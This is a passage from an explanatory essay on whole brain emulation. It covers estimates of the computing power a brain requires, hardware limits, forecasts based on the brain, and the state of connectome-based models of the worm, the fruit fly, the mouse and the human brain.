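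His method is easy to follow with the figures used earlier. Take 86 billion neurons with 2,000 synapses each, which makes 172 trillion synapses. If each receives one spike a second, and the computer responds to a spike by adding one number to the receiving neuron's voltage, the total is

$$8.6 \times 10^{10} \times 2{,}000 \times 1 \times 1 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{14} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

The inputs are uncertain, so the calculation needs a low and a high version too.

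| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| FLOPs for each spike at a synapse | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | $8.6 \times 10^{12}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{14}$ | $8.6 \times 10^{16}$ |

One published estimate is that tracking the changing current after a spike takes 40 FLOPs, so the allowance of 100 leaves some room for learning and other complications. The outer columns, when rounded, give Carlsmith's central range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. He thinks $10^{15}$ is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ is needed. He warns that the people he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures, and that neuroscientists have no consensus.

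### Why the estimates differ so much

Carlsmith's calculation counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, typically a thousand times a second. Counting those updates alone multiplies the middle estimate by 1,000, to $1.7 \times 10^{17}$.

It also explains much of the difference between Carlsmith's estimate and that of Sandberg and Bostrom, whose 2008 roadmap gives $10^{18}$ FLOP/s for a model with spiking neurons. Carlsmith points out that even this figure looks inconsistent with their usual method, since 10 FLOPs per millisecond for each of $10^{15}$ synapses would come to $10^{19}$ FLOP/s.

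The rest of the spread comes from how detailed the model is. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure falls to $10^{15}$ for a model of whole populations of neurons, and rises to $10^{25}$ for one that tracks the chemicals of metabolism, $10^{27}$ for the states of protein complexes and $10^{43}$ for the random behaviour of single molecules. The levels of detail that most participants at their workshop favoured span $10^{18}$ to $10^{25}$, a ten-million-fold range.

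A model of the brain also has to calculate when each neuron fires. This can take a lot of computing, even though there are thousands of times more synapses than neurons, because a neuron's voltage changes continuously and a model usually updates it every millisecond. A simple spiking model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond, or about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which represents the ion channels that produce a spike, takes 120 FLOPs per tenth of a millisecond, or about $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the second is probably more than a machine would need to match the brain's abilities.

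Learning and chemical signals add little to his total. With backpropagation, a network needs only about two or three times as much computing, and new synapses grow so rarely that a computer could do many calculations for each one without adding much. Neuropeptides and most other chemical signals act slowly and on many cells at once. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so including them with the same amount of computing per cell would only double the total.

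Gap junctions are a possible exception because they are active even without spikes. In a model that updates them every millisecond, they would need more computing than ordinary synapses if there were more than one gap junction for every thousand synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists don't seem to treat them as central, which isn't a very strong reason.

### A deep network in place of every neuron

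The seven-layer network that Beniaguev, Segev and London needed to imitate one cortical cell makes a much larger total possible. Its first layer combines 1,278 inputs, over 35 time steps, into 128 channels. Each of the other six layers combines 128 channels into 128 more in the same way. The number of multiplications per simulated millisecond is

$$1{,}278 \times 35 \times 128 + 6 \times 128 \times 35 \times 128 \approx 9.2 \text{ million}$$

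Each multiplication comes with an addition, and there are 1,000 milliseconds in a second, so one neuron requires about $1.8 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s, compared with 2,000 FLOP/s in the middle estimate above.

| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| One addition per incoming spike | 2,000 | $1.7 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13,000 | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ |
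| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 1.2 million | $1.0 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Seven-layer deep network | 18 billion | $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ |

The total is now about nine million times the first one. The increase is much more than 900-fold because each of the 900 artificial units said to match one neuron has thousands of connections and recalculates its output every millisecond.

Carlsmith does the same calculation with 100 billion neurons and gets $2 \times 10^{21}$. He takes the result seriously as a sign of hidden complexity but gives it little weight, because it was a single result, unpublished at the time, and the network had to predict the voltage and individual spikes very precisely. A neuron that is hard to predict also isn't necessarily doing anything clever, just as the fact that a supercomputer can struggle to predict a hurricane doesn't mean the hurricane can do whatever the supercomputer can.

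Later work has supported his caution. The Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, a much smaller model, has only a few thousand parameters. If it has 5,000 and uses each one once a millisecond for a multiplication and an addition, it requires $10^7$ FLOP/s, and the whole brain would require about $9 \times 10^{17}$. Using it only for the 16 billion neurons of the neocortex, and something much simpler for the small cells that fill the cerebellum, would reduce the total to about $2 \times 10^{17}$, just above the top of Carlsmith's range. These models still leave out slow changes inside the cell, so an emulation could need more.

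Carlsmith credits Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of the AI company Anthropic, with another reason to think that dendrites don't add much computation. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and passes the sum through a function that takes 10 FLOPs, for a total of 1,010. Splitting the inputs among 10 branches, each with its own function, raises the total to only 1,120. Because a dendrite is a tree, it can't have more branching points than inputs, so the total can rise at most about 11-fold. The argument is weaker if the computer has to recalculate every branch each millisecond when spikes arrive only once a second, since 100 branches could then make the neuron take 100 times as much computation.

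Physics also suggests that the brain itself isn't performing $10^{21}$ operations a second. By a result called Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ uses at least $kT \ln 2$ of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature that is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. The brain's 20 watts could therefore pay for at most

$$\frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21} \text{ erased bits per second}$$

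If each operation erased 8 bits, the deep-network brain would need nearly twice that much energy, even with perfect efficiency. Carlsmith doesn't consider such arguments airtight. They set an upper bound on what the brain itself does, but a digital imitation of a physical process can take far more operations than the process itself.

### Chips that wait for data

In 2020, Carlsmith noted that an Nvidia V100, a chip costing about $10,000, could perform $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, and that the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could perform $4 \times 10^{17}$. Nvidia's H100, which many AI companies were still using in 2025, reaches about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s at the low precision common in AI. By Carlsmith's best guess, one H100 does enough arithmetic for a human brain. El Capitan, the fastest machine on the main supercomputer ranking in 2025, reached about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s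 at high precision. The largest AI data centres of 2026 each have several hundred thousand newer chips and reach very roughly $10^{21}$ FLOP/s, close to the total for the deep-network brain.

A computer that can't run a brain emulation in real time can still run it more slowly. If the emulation needs $10^{21}$ FLOP/s and the computer supplies $10^{18}$, the emulated person takes almost 17 hours to think a one-minute thought. This would be too slow for conversation but enough to show that the emulation works.

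Yet the emulation memo's estimate was 10,000 to 40,000 H100s for one human brain. Much of the difference comes from memory, since Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough of it and can move data fast enough. An H100 has 80 gigabytes. At the memo's allowance of 100 bits per synapse, 170 trillion synapses take up about 2,100 terabytes, which would fill roughly 27,000 chips. Even Moravec's allowance of one byte per synapse would fill about 2,100 chips, while the additions in the middle estimate would use only a sixth of one chip's computing capacity.

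The time it takes to read data from memory also limits the speed of a simulation. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory, and a spike at a synapse may need only one operation. Reading through the whole memory takes about 24 milliseconds. If the model has to read every synapse every millisecond, running it in real time therefore takes about 24 times as many chips as storing it, or more than 600,000, and most of their arithmetic units will be idle.

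Language models get around this by using each weight for many customers' requests at once. Copies of an emulated brain could share their synapses in the same way, but only while the synapses stayed fixed. Once each copy started learning, it would need its own set.

The chips must also exchange spikes. A neuron's targets may be spread over many chips, all of which must receive the neuron's spike before they can calculate the next step. Connections between servers are usually dozens of times slower than a chip's own memory, and adding chips to get more memory sends more spikes across those connections. AI Impacts based an estimate on this kind of traffic. It estimated how many signals pass between neurons each second, compared the result with the ratio of communication to arithmetic in existing computers, and arrived at about $10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s.

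Brain simulations ran into hardware limits years ago. According to Carlsmith, storing the synaptic weights in Izhikevich's simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more than he had, so the program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations on large clusters of graphics chips have since approached the scale of a human brain, though with simplified neurons. A single chip can now run a model of an entire insect nervous system.

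### Forecasts that use the brain as a yardstick

If AGI needs about as much computing power as a brain, one can try to use the falling price of computers to predict when it will arrive. Moravec (1998) predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. By his own measure he was right, since the V100 reached his estimate of $10^{14}$ operations per second for about $10,000, but in 2020 a V100 still did not have human abilities.

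Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to fix this kind of forecast in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her main improvement was to estimate the computing needed to train a system as well as to run it. Training can take far more, as in an image-recognition network Carlsmith cites, which used a billion times as much computing in training as it needs to classify one picture.

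Cotra considered several possible sizes for the training run. At the low end, a machine might learn as efficiently as a child and need about $10^{24}$ operations, the number a brain performs at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s in about 30 years, or a billion seconds. At the high end, training might have to repeat the work of evolution, which she put at about $10^{41}$ operations. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which combined a model of roughly brain size with the amount of data that artificial networks seem to need. She then estimated how quickly chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and companies would spend more. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

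Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He compared the approach to predicting AGI from the date when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, the power the brain consumes. He added that a new algorithm might cut the required computing by a huge factor, and that biology could not be used to predict when it would be discovered. Defenders of Cotra's report replied that it was more useful for setting a rough outer limit than for picking a year.

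The evidence by 2026 does not fully support either side. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI finished in 2022, at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. That is 20 times the figure for a human childhood, yet few people thought GPT-4 was AGI. So a lifetime's worth of computing was not enough with the algorithms of the time, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But AI systems have improved enormously as companies have spent more on computing, and the basic assumption behind Cotra's forecast was that they would.

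His objection is strongest against forecasts about AI in general. It is much weaker against forecasts about whole brain emulation, where the number of synapses and the computation needed to update them determine the size of the computer. Brain-like AGI is somewhere in between, because its engineers can write the brain's algorithms in whatever way suits a chip.

### Knowing what to run

The worm *C. elegans* suggests that people can have enough computing power to simulate a nervous system without knowing how to do it. Simulating its 302 neurons with the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about $4 \times 10^8$ FLOP/s, which a phone can supply. Giving each neuron its own seven-layer network would take about $5 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s, which one graphics card can supply. Carlsmith notes that nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations, and that computing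 power doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

More data might not be enough either. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard methods from their field on a simulation of an old microprocessor, the 6502. They could observe and alter every part of it. The methods revealed interesting patterns but gave no useful account of how the chip processes information.

An emulation team can hope to do without such an account, but it may need more computing power as a result. Carlsmith imagines applying the same methods to a V100 without knowing how it works. The chip has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles a second. Allowing one operation per transistor per cycle gives $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s, around 200,000 times what the chip can do. When a group of enthusiasts simulated the 6502 transistor by transistor, their computer took about a million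 of its own cycles to simulate each cycle of the chip.

Brains may contain similar slack. Recordings from local networks of thousands of neurons suggest that their joint activity varies along only about ten independent directions, perhaps because the brain uses many unreliable cells to represent one quantity. A program that tracked those quantities directly could need far less computing than one that simulated the cells, but its programmers would have to know what the quantities were and how they changed.

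## Whether a measured nervous system can be made to run

Alan Turing wrote a small program for the computer at the University of Manchester. It used 1,000 units of storage and, given a sixteen-digit number, returned another number within two seconds. Turing (1950) defied anyone to learn enough from the program's answers to predict its answer to a number they hadn't tried, and he thought even a thousand years wouldn't be long enough to do so.

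The arithmetic supports his claim. There are about $10^{16}$ sixteen-digit numbers, so trying them all at two seconds each would take more than 600 million years. A thousand years of trials would cover about one in 630,000. If the program scrambles its input thoroughly, the replies already collected reveal very little about the rest.

Turing was defending the possibility of thinking machines against the argument that humans can't be machines because no laws govern everything they do. He had written a program that obeyed exact laws an observer would never discover, so failing to find laws of human behaviour doesn't show that there are none.

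In *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*, Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017) turn the remark into a bet about modelling the brain. They accept that researchers now have two advantages, measurements of activity inside the brain and computers that can test thousands of candidate equations a second. But working out even the Manchester program might mean testing more equations than there are atoms in the observable universe, and they expect a brain to require more still.

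That number is based on a search by guesswork. Someone who could read the Manchester computer's memory and knew how the machine carried out instructions could have copied the program in an afternoon without learning what it was for. Turing's remark therefore counts against attempts to reconstruct a mind from its outputs, for example by training a language model on a diary. An emulation team would examine the brain itself, so its prospects depend on how much it can read there.

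### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the 6502, a chip whose insides researchers can read completely. It was the processor in the Apple I computer, and an almost identical chip ran Atari's games console. To simulate the 6502, enthusiasts had removed its casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, much as connectomics teams trace neurons. Their simulation is accurate enough to run the original Atari games.

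Jonas and Kording simulated the chip starting up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated each game as a behaviour of an animal and applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the chip. In the table, a register is a small store for numbers, and the accumulator is the register that holds the results of arithmetic.

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
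| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types, including one that stores data | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,560 removals stopped every game, 1,565 made no difference, and some stopped only one game | No transistor is specific to a game; each belongs to a general circuit, such as one that adds |
| Comparing a transistor's activity with the picture | A few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel | Those transistors don't directly control brightness |
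| Looking for transistors that switch together | Weak links between pairs but strong ones across large groups, as in brains | What the groups were doing |
| Averaging activity over small areas | Rhythms that look like brain waves | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Checking whether one area's past activity helps predict another's | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator | Other real influences, such as that of the accumulator on the registers |
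| Reducing all the activity to six underlying signals | Signals that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip processes information |

An engineering student can explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result. None of the methods led to that description.

Jonas and Kording's study of a chip is discouraging for understanding the brain, but more encouraging for copying it than the study's reputation suggests. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported the conclusion as "we are far from duplicating the brain with electronics", even though a working duplicate of the chip was running throughout the study. Jonas and Kording say that the chip's wiring map was the crucial first step in building that duplicate. The people who made the simulator needed the connections and the rule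 that a transistor follows, but they didn't need to discover how Donkey Kong works.

That rule was easy to obtain because the chip's transistors are all of one type, have three terminals and always respond to the same input in the same way. A human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, which respond somewhat randomly and have thousands of inputs each. The chip shows that a map can be enough to make a copy when combined with the rules for how the parts behave. For brains, most of what is missing is those rules.

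An obvious objection to this exercise is that a brain isn't a microprocessor. A processor's designers intend the same transistors to run any program, so nobody should expect to find a transistor specific to Donkey Kong. In *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette doubts that brains are programmable in this way and asks who or what would be free to set the synapses to suit some goal. If evolution and development tie parts of the brain to particular jobs, removing one of those parts might reveal more than removing a transistor does.

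Jonas and Kording accept much of this. They note that brains are analogue, slow and massively parallel, and that a large mammal's brain has far more specialised parts than the 6502. But they argue that most of these differences ought to make the chip easier to analyse, so there is little reason to trust methods that fail on it. Their argument seems fair for methods that average activity or look for correlations. It is less convincing for the method of removing parts to see what changes, since neurologists have learned a good deal from patients with damage to particular brain areas, such as those involved in speech.

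### Different settings, same activity

A team that knows the form of the rules still has to find the numbers that go into them, such as the strength of each synapse and the number of ion channels in each cell. Recordings of the brain's activity often can't determine these numbers, because very different values can produce the same activity, a property biologists call degeneracy.

The integrate-and-fire neuron from earlier shows how this happens. Let $\tau$ be the time constant of its leak, $\theta$ the height of its threshold above rest, and $D$ the rise in voltage that a steady current would cause if nothing interrupted it. Ignoring the recovery time, the interval between spikes is

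$$T = \tau \ln\frac{D}{D - \theta}$$

Two hypothetical neurons, A and B, both have a threshold 20 millivolts above rest. Neuron A has a time constant of 10 milliseconds and a drive of 30 millivolts. Neuron B leaks half as fast, with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, and has a drive of 47.3 millivolts. Both fire every 11 milliseconds, so someone who recorded only their spikes couldn't tell them apart.

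If an experimenter halves both drives, neuron A gets 15 millivolts and stops firing, while neuron B gets 23.7 and still fires about 27 times a second. A model that reproduced A's recording using B's settings would therefore seem correct until conditions changed. The zebrafish experiment described earlier would switch neurons on and off to catch such mistakes.

Real circuits have many more settings to trade off against one another. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated over 20 million versions of a small circuit from the crustacean stomach, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the cells. More than 400,000 versions produced a rhythm like the real one, and some of these had very different settings from one another.

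Degeneracy helps a team that only wants a working machine. If hundreds of thousands of settings produce the right rhythm, the team doesn't have to find the exact one that a particular animal uses. But it can't safely average measurements from different animals. In 2002 Jorge Golowasch, Marder and colleagues showed that averaging the settings of several model neurons that behave alike can produce a neuron that behaves differently from all of them. A "generic" human brain assembled from many people's data could have the same problem in billions of cells.

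### Why nobody has a digital worm

Sceptics of emulation often cite the worm *C. elegans*. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, and forty years later nobody has built a faithful emulation of the worm.

The original map of the worm's nervous system was incomplete. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, published in 2011, it left a major gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's underside. Earlier attempts to fill the gap had assumed, without good reason, that a few reconstructed neurons were typical of the others. The map also didn't show how strong each connection was or whether it excited or inhibited the receiving cell. Most of the worm's neurons communicate through smoothly varying voltages, so a modeller can't simply use the rules for spiking neurons.

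Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the wiring predicts how signals travel. They engineered worms whose neurons switch on when hit by a beam of light and glow when active. In 113 immobilised worms, they stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes and watched the rest. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and 6% of those measured showed a reliable response by their strict statistical test.

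They then simulated the same experiment using the connectome, with the sign of each connection estimated from gene activity. Pairs with large simulated responses did tend to have larger real ones. But many neurons responded strongly when the simulation gave almost no response, and many directly wired pairs showed no response at all. Randi and colleagues measured the overall fit with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

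where $y_i$ is a measured response, $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted one and $\bar{y}$ the average. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The connectome model scored below 0.

The signs and strengths assigned to the connections might have been wrong, so Randi and colleagues had a computer choose the best ones, without adding connections that weren't in the map. The fit improved but stayed poor. They also tested 18 mutant worms that can't properly release many of the chemicals that travel outside synapses. These worms had fewer working connections, and their signals matched the wiring somewhat better. In normal worms, some of the chemical signals acted in less than a second, so a modeller can't treat them all as slow background effects.

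The neurons AFD and AIY show how misleading a map can be. AFD excites AIY overall, but the connection looks inhibitory because AFD releases glutamate, which inhibits AIY. AFD also releases a neuropeptide that excites AIY, and this effect is stronger.

Chemical signals explain only part of the mismatch, since the fit was still poor in the mutants. Responses also varied between worms and from one trial to the next, perhaps because of each worm's recent history. The experiment itself may have contributed, because it used immobilised worms, which were less active than normal ones. Even so, the measured signals predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than models built from the wiring did, which suggests that researchers can build considerably better models by measuring how each neuron affects the others.

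Worm models with virtual bodies have reproduced some behaviour. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in the 2010s, combined the worm's wiring with models of its ion channels, muscles and body. BAAIWorm, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, added a closed loop in which the worm's movements change what it senses, and what it senses changes how it moves. Its worm can zigzag towards a simulated attractant. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) calls both projects remarkable given their small budgets but says the resulting behaviour is limited and often inaccurate.

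Other researchers have modelled only part of the nervous system. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in 2025, describes a model of a core group of neurons that help the worm move forwards or backwards. Left alone, the model settles into a state that favours forward movement, in line with other evidence about the worm's wiring. The researchers also stimulated one simulated neuron at a time and compared the responses with those that Randi and colleagues had measured.

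The criterion for success isn't obvious. *OpenWorm*, a 2014 paper from the project, discusses a proposal by the computer scientist David Harel for a version of Turing's imitation game, in which a model passes if people can't distinguish its behaviour from a worm's. That test is reasonable for a simulation but not sufficient for an emulation, because degeneracy means that a model could behave like a worm while working differently inside. OpenWorm's developers intended to use it alongside tests of the model's parts.

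The worm is strong evidence that a wiring diagram isn't enough to emulate a nervous system. It is weaker evidence against emulation itself, because nobody yet has the other measurements emulation requires, even for an animal this small, and few people have been paid to collect them.

### One equation for every neuron in a fly

Work on the fruit fly has been more encouraging. In October 2024 the FlyWire project, led from Princeton, published the connectome of an adult fly's brain. Earlier modellers had to guess much of the wiring. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, from 2019, used 20,089 neurons, with connections that software predicted from the neurons' shapes.

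Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons using a version of the FlyWire map. Each one is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with the same settings. If $v$ is a neuron's voltage and $g$ is the input it is currently receiving, then

$$20\,\frac{dv}{dt} = g - (v + 52), \qquad 5\,\frac{dg}{dt} = -g$$

with time in milliseconds and voltage in millivolts. The resting voltage is −52 and the threshold is −45. When another neuron fires, $g$ jumps by 0.275 for each synapse between the two after a short delay, upwards if that neuron is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory.

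If a neuron at rest receives a spike through 100 excitatory synapses, its input jumps by 27.5. The input fades quickly and the membrane responds slowly, so the voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts before it falls again. The neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, which two such spikes would exceed by arriving together and raising the voltage by 8.7 millivolts.

Shiu and colleagues tuned only one number, 0.275. They chose it so that firing the fly's sugar sensors 100 times a second would drive the motor neuron MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps the fly extend its proboscis to feed. Everything else came from the connectome, from software that predicts each neuron's neurotransmitter, or from earlier experiments and models.

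The model doesn't account for gap junctions, neuropeptides, the shapes of neurons, neurons that don't spike, or internal states such as hunger. It treats each neuron as purely excitatory or purely inhibitory, and it assumes that no neuron fires unless stimulated. Its synapses never change, so it can't learn.

The model works surprisingly well for the circuits that Shiu and colleagues tested. Stimulating its sugar sensors activated MN9 every time. This result depends on the fly's actual wiring. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, keeping the same overall mix, MN9 activated in only 1 of 100 simulations.

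In their largest test, they used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause it, and 10 did. Of the 95 it had predicted would do nothing, 4 caused movement. The model was right about 101 of the 106, or 95%. But 92 of the 106 types had no effect, so always predicting no movement would have scored 87%. The more informative result is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that cause movement, with one false alarm.

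Of the 164 predictions that could be checked, 91% agreed with experiments. Without the large test, which included many easy negatives, 84% agreed. Futurism reported 95% accuracy, which matches the large test but not the paper's overall result.

Some of the model's correct predictions were new. Researchers had thought that sensory neurons labelled Ir94e attracted flies to food. In the model these neurons suppressed feeding, though unlike bitter-sensing neurons they couldn't fully block the response to strong sugar. Living flies behaved the same way. The model also did well on antennal grooming, which uses a separate circuit. In that circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, through 103 and 78 synapses, but in the model only the first group activated it strongly. Recordings from living flies confirmed this.

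The model's wrong predictions are as informative as its correct ones. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis but has no such effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third, which helps drive MN9. In a living fly, activating Phantom probably releases the third neuron from inhibition. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. The model also gets a neuron called Usnea wrong. Usnea seems to work through neuropeptides, because when Shiu and colleagues disrupted neuropeptide processing in that cell, this had the same effect as silencing it.

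They also varied the model's assumptions. Changing the strength of synapses by 30% in either direction lowered the accuracy only to 85% or 88%. But treating glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory eliminated the effect of bitter tastes and raised the rate of false alarms in the large test from 1% to 16%. A copy of these circuits can apparently tolerate imprecise synapse strengths as long as the synapses are correctly labeled as excitatory or inhibitory.

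The fly and worm tests were too different to show that wiring predicts activity well in flies and badly in worms. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about short routes from a sense organ to a muscle, and they warn that the model's firing rates are probably inaccurate. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons across the worm's head. The fly model might do badly on a test like that, and Shiu and colleagues expect it to fail where neuromodulation is extensive.

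The fly model is still far from a faithful emulation. Schons's minimum standard for one includes neurons with several compartments, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. The model has a measured wiring diagram and runs at the timescale of spikes, but it has none of these other features.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walks, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross described the fly as the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours, and wrote that viewers were seeing "a copy of a biological brain".

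Most of the brain model in the video was already public. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon released code for the model, but that code builds on the 2024 paper. The new part was the link between the brain and the body, which Eon hadn't released when the article appeared.

The connectome supplied the wiring between the simulated neurons, but the body came from NeuroMechFly v2, a physics model developed at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. The connectome also couldn't fully specify how to control the legs, because the neurons that drive a fly's leg muscles are in its ventral nerve cord, roughly the equivalent of a spinal cord, and the FlyWire map covers only the brain. Even the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the cord are incomplete in the map. Someone therefore had to decide how activity in the simulated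 brain would turn into steps. NeuroMechFly comes with controllers for this purpose, and Schons says its walking and grooming come from a blend of biologically inspired control methods.

Feeding is a better case for Eon than walking, because the proboscis's motor neurons are in the brain. A simulated taste of sugar can activate the motor neuron MN9 through the fly's own wiring, and only the last step, from MN9 to a moving proboscis, has to be engineered. For walking, the brain might supply little more than commands such as "go" and "turn left", while engineered software works out how to move the six legs.

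Neither The Decoder nor Futurism quoted a neuroscientist from outside the company. The limits that Shiu and his colleagues listed in 2024, including the absence of neuropeptides, hunger and learning, apply to any fly built on their model. Eon could answer the main doubt by repeating the shuffling test. If the virtual fly still walked and groomed normally with a scrambled connectome, the controllers would be producing the behavior, but if it stopped, the wiring would be responsible for much of it.

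### Bigger simulations

Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, which Wissner-Gross calls a question "of scale, not of kind". But fly modellers started with a complete wiring diagram, while the largest piece of mouse brain mapped in detail is about 0.2% of the whole. Mapping the rest would cost at least $100 million, even on the optimistic estimates discussed earlier.

Mouse modellers use statistics to fill the gap. A 2020 model of part of the visual cortex, which Schons describes, has about 52,000 neurons. Its builders inferred the connections from several kinds of experiment, then adjusted them until the firing resembled recordings from living mice. In November 2025 the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, and Japanese collaborators announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. It has almost ten million neurons with branching shapes and 26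 billion synapses, but nobody has mapped those synapses in any one mouse.

In 2024 a group led from Fudan University in Shanghai published a model with up to 86 billion simple spiking neurons, about as many as a human brain has, and 47.8 trillion synapses, a quarter to a third of the human number. It ran on about 14,000 graphics chips, roughly 120 times slower than real time. According to Schons, the connections between the chips limited the simulation. The group based the model's wiring on MRI scans, which can't show individual synapses.

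The Fudan model can reproduce the slow signals that MRI scanners pick up from a resting brain. This is a weak test of how closely the model matches the brain, because each signal averages over a huge number of neurons, and many different networks would produce similar averages.

A model's size matters little if its connections are wrong. The shuffled fly had as many neurons and synapses as the accurate model, and the same mix of strong and weak connections, but it almost never responded to sugar. A human-scale model with guessed connections is much more like the shuffled fly than the accurate one. In the largest piece of human cortex mapped at the level of synapses, about a cubic millimetre, people had fully checked only 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

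These projects do test whether computers can handle a network that large, and they let researchers try out ideas about how brain regions interact. A team that one day had the right neural connections would need that experience.

### Maps without recordings, recordings without maps

To test whether a model is faithful, researchers need data on both wiring and activity, preferably from the same brain. They don't have a complete set of both for any animal. The recording figures below are from Schons, and most of the other information is from him and from Zanichelli and colleagues.

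| Animal | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Complete | About 50% | Crawl, with limited and often inaccurate behaviour |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain scanned, checking under way | About 80% | Swim in response to what they see |
| Fruit fly | Complete | About 1% | Predict parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 0.2% of the brain | About 2% | Imitate activity in areas of cortex |
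| Human | About a cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Close to 0% | Match averaged signals from scanners |

The recordings capture less than even these percentages suggest. Most come from calcium imaging, which tracks a slow chemical trace of activity and typically takes between 1 and 30 readings a second. A neuron can fire several times between readings. No method has yet captured single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The recordings also last only minutes or hours, so they provide little information about how a brain changes over a lifetime.

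The zebrafish is closest to having both kinds of data. ZAPBench, a public benchmark, uses recordings from the fish in the Harvard, Google and Janelia project. Modellers try to predict the activity of the fish's neurons from their activity a moment before. Once the map of that fish's brain is finished, modellers will be able to measure how much knowing the wiring improves their predictions. If the improvement is small, the missing information is probably in the chemistry or in the rules that individual cells follow.

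For larger brains, recordings of neural activity may never be as complete as maps of structure. Microscopes can image a preserved brain for years, but recording has to be done without killing the animal, and light doesn't travel far through living brain tissue. Schons thinks that good whole-brain recordings of small insects could come soon, while those of mice may not arrive until late this century, if at all. An emulation of a mouse or a person would therefore depend on working out what most neurons do from their shape, connections and molecules.

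Even with far more computing power, scientists would have to infer the function of some neurons in a human brain, according to a May 2026 article from the Allen Institute. The article still describes a full emulation of the human brain as "a matter of when, not if", citing scientists' estimates that it is probably a few decades away and that full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly brains could take three to eight years.

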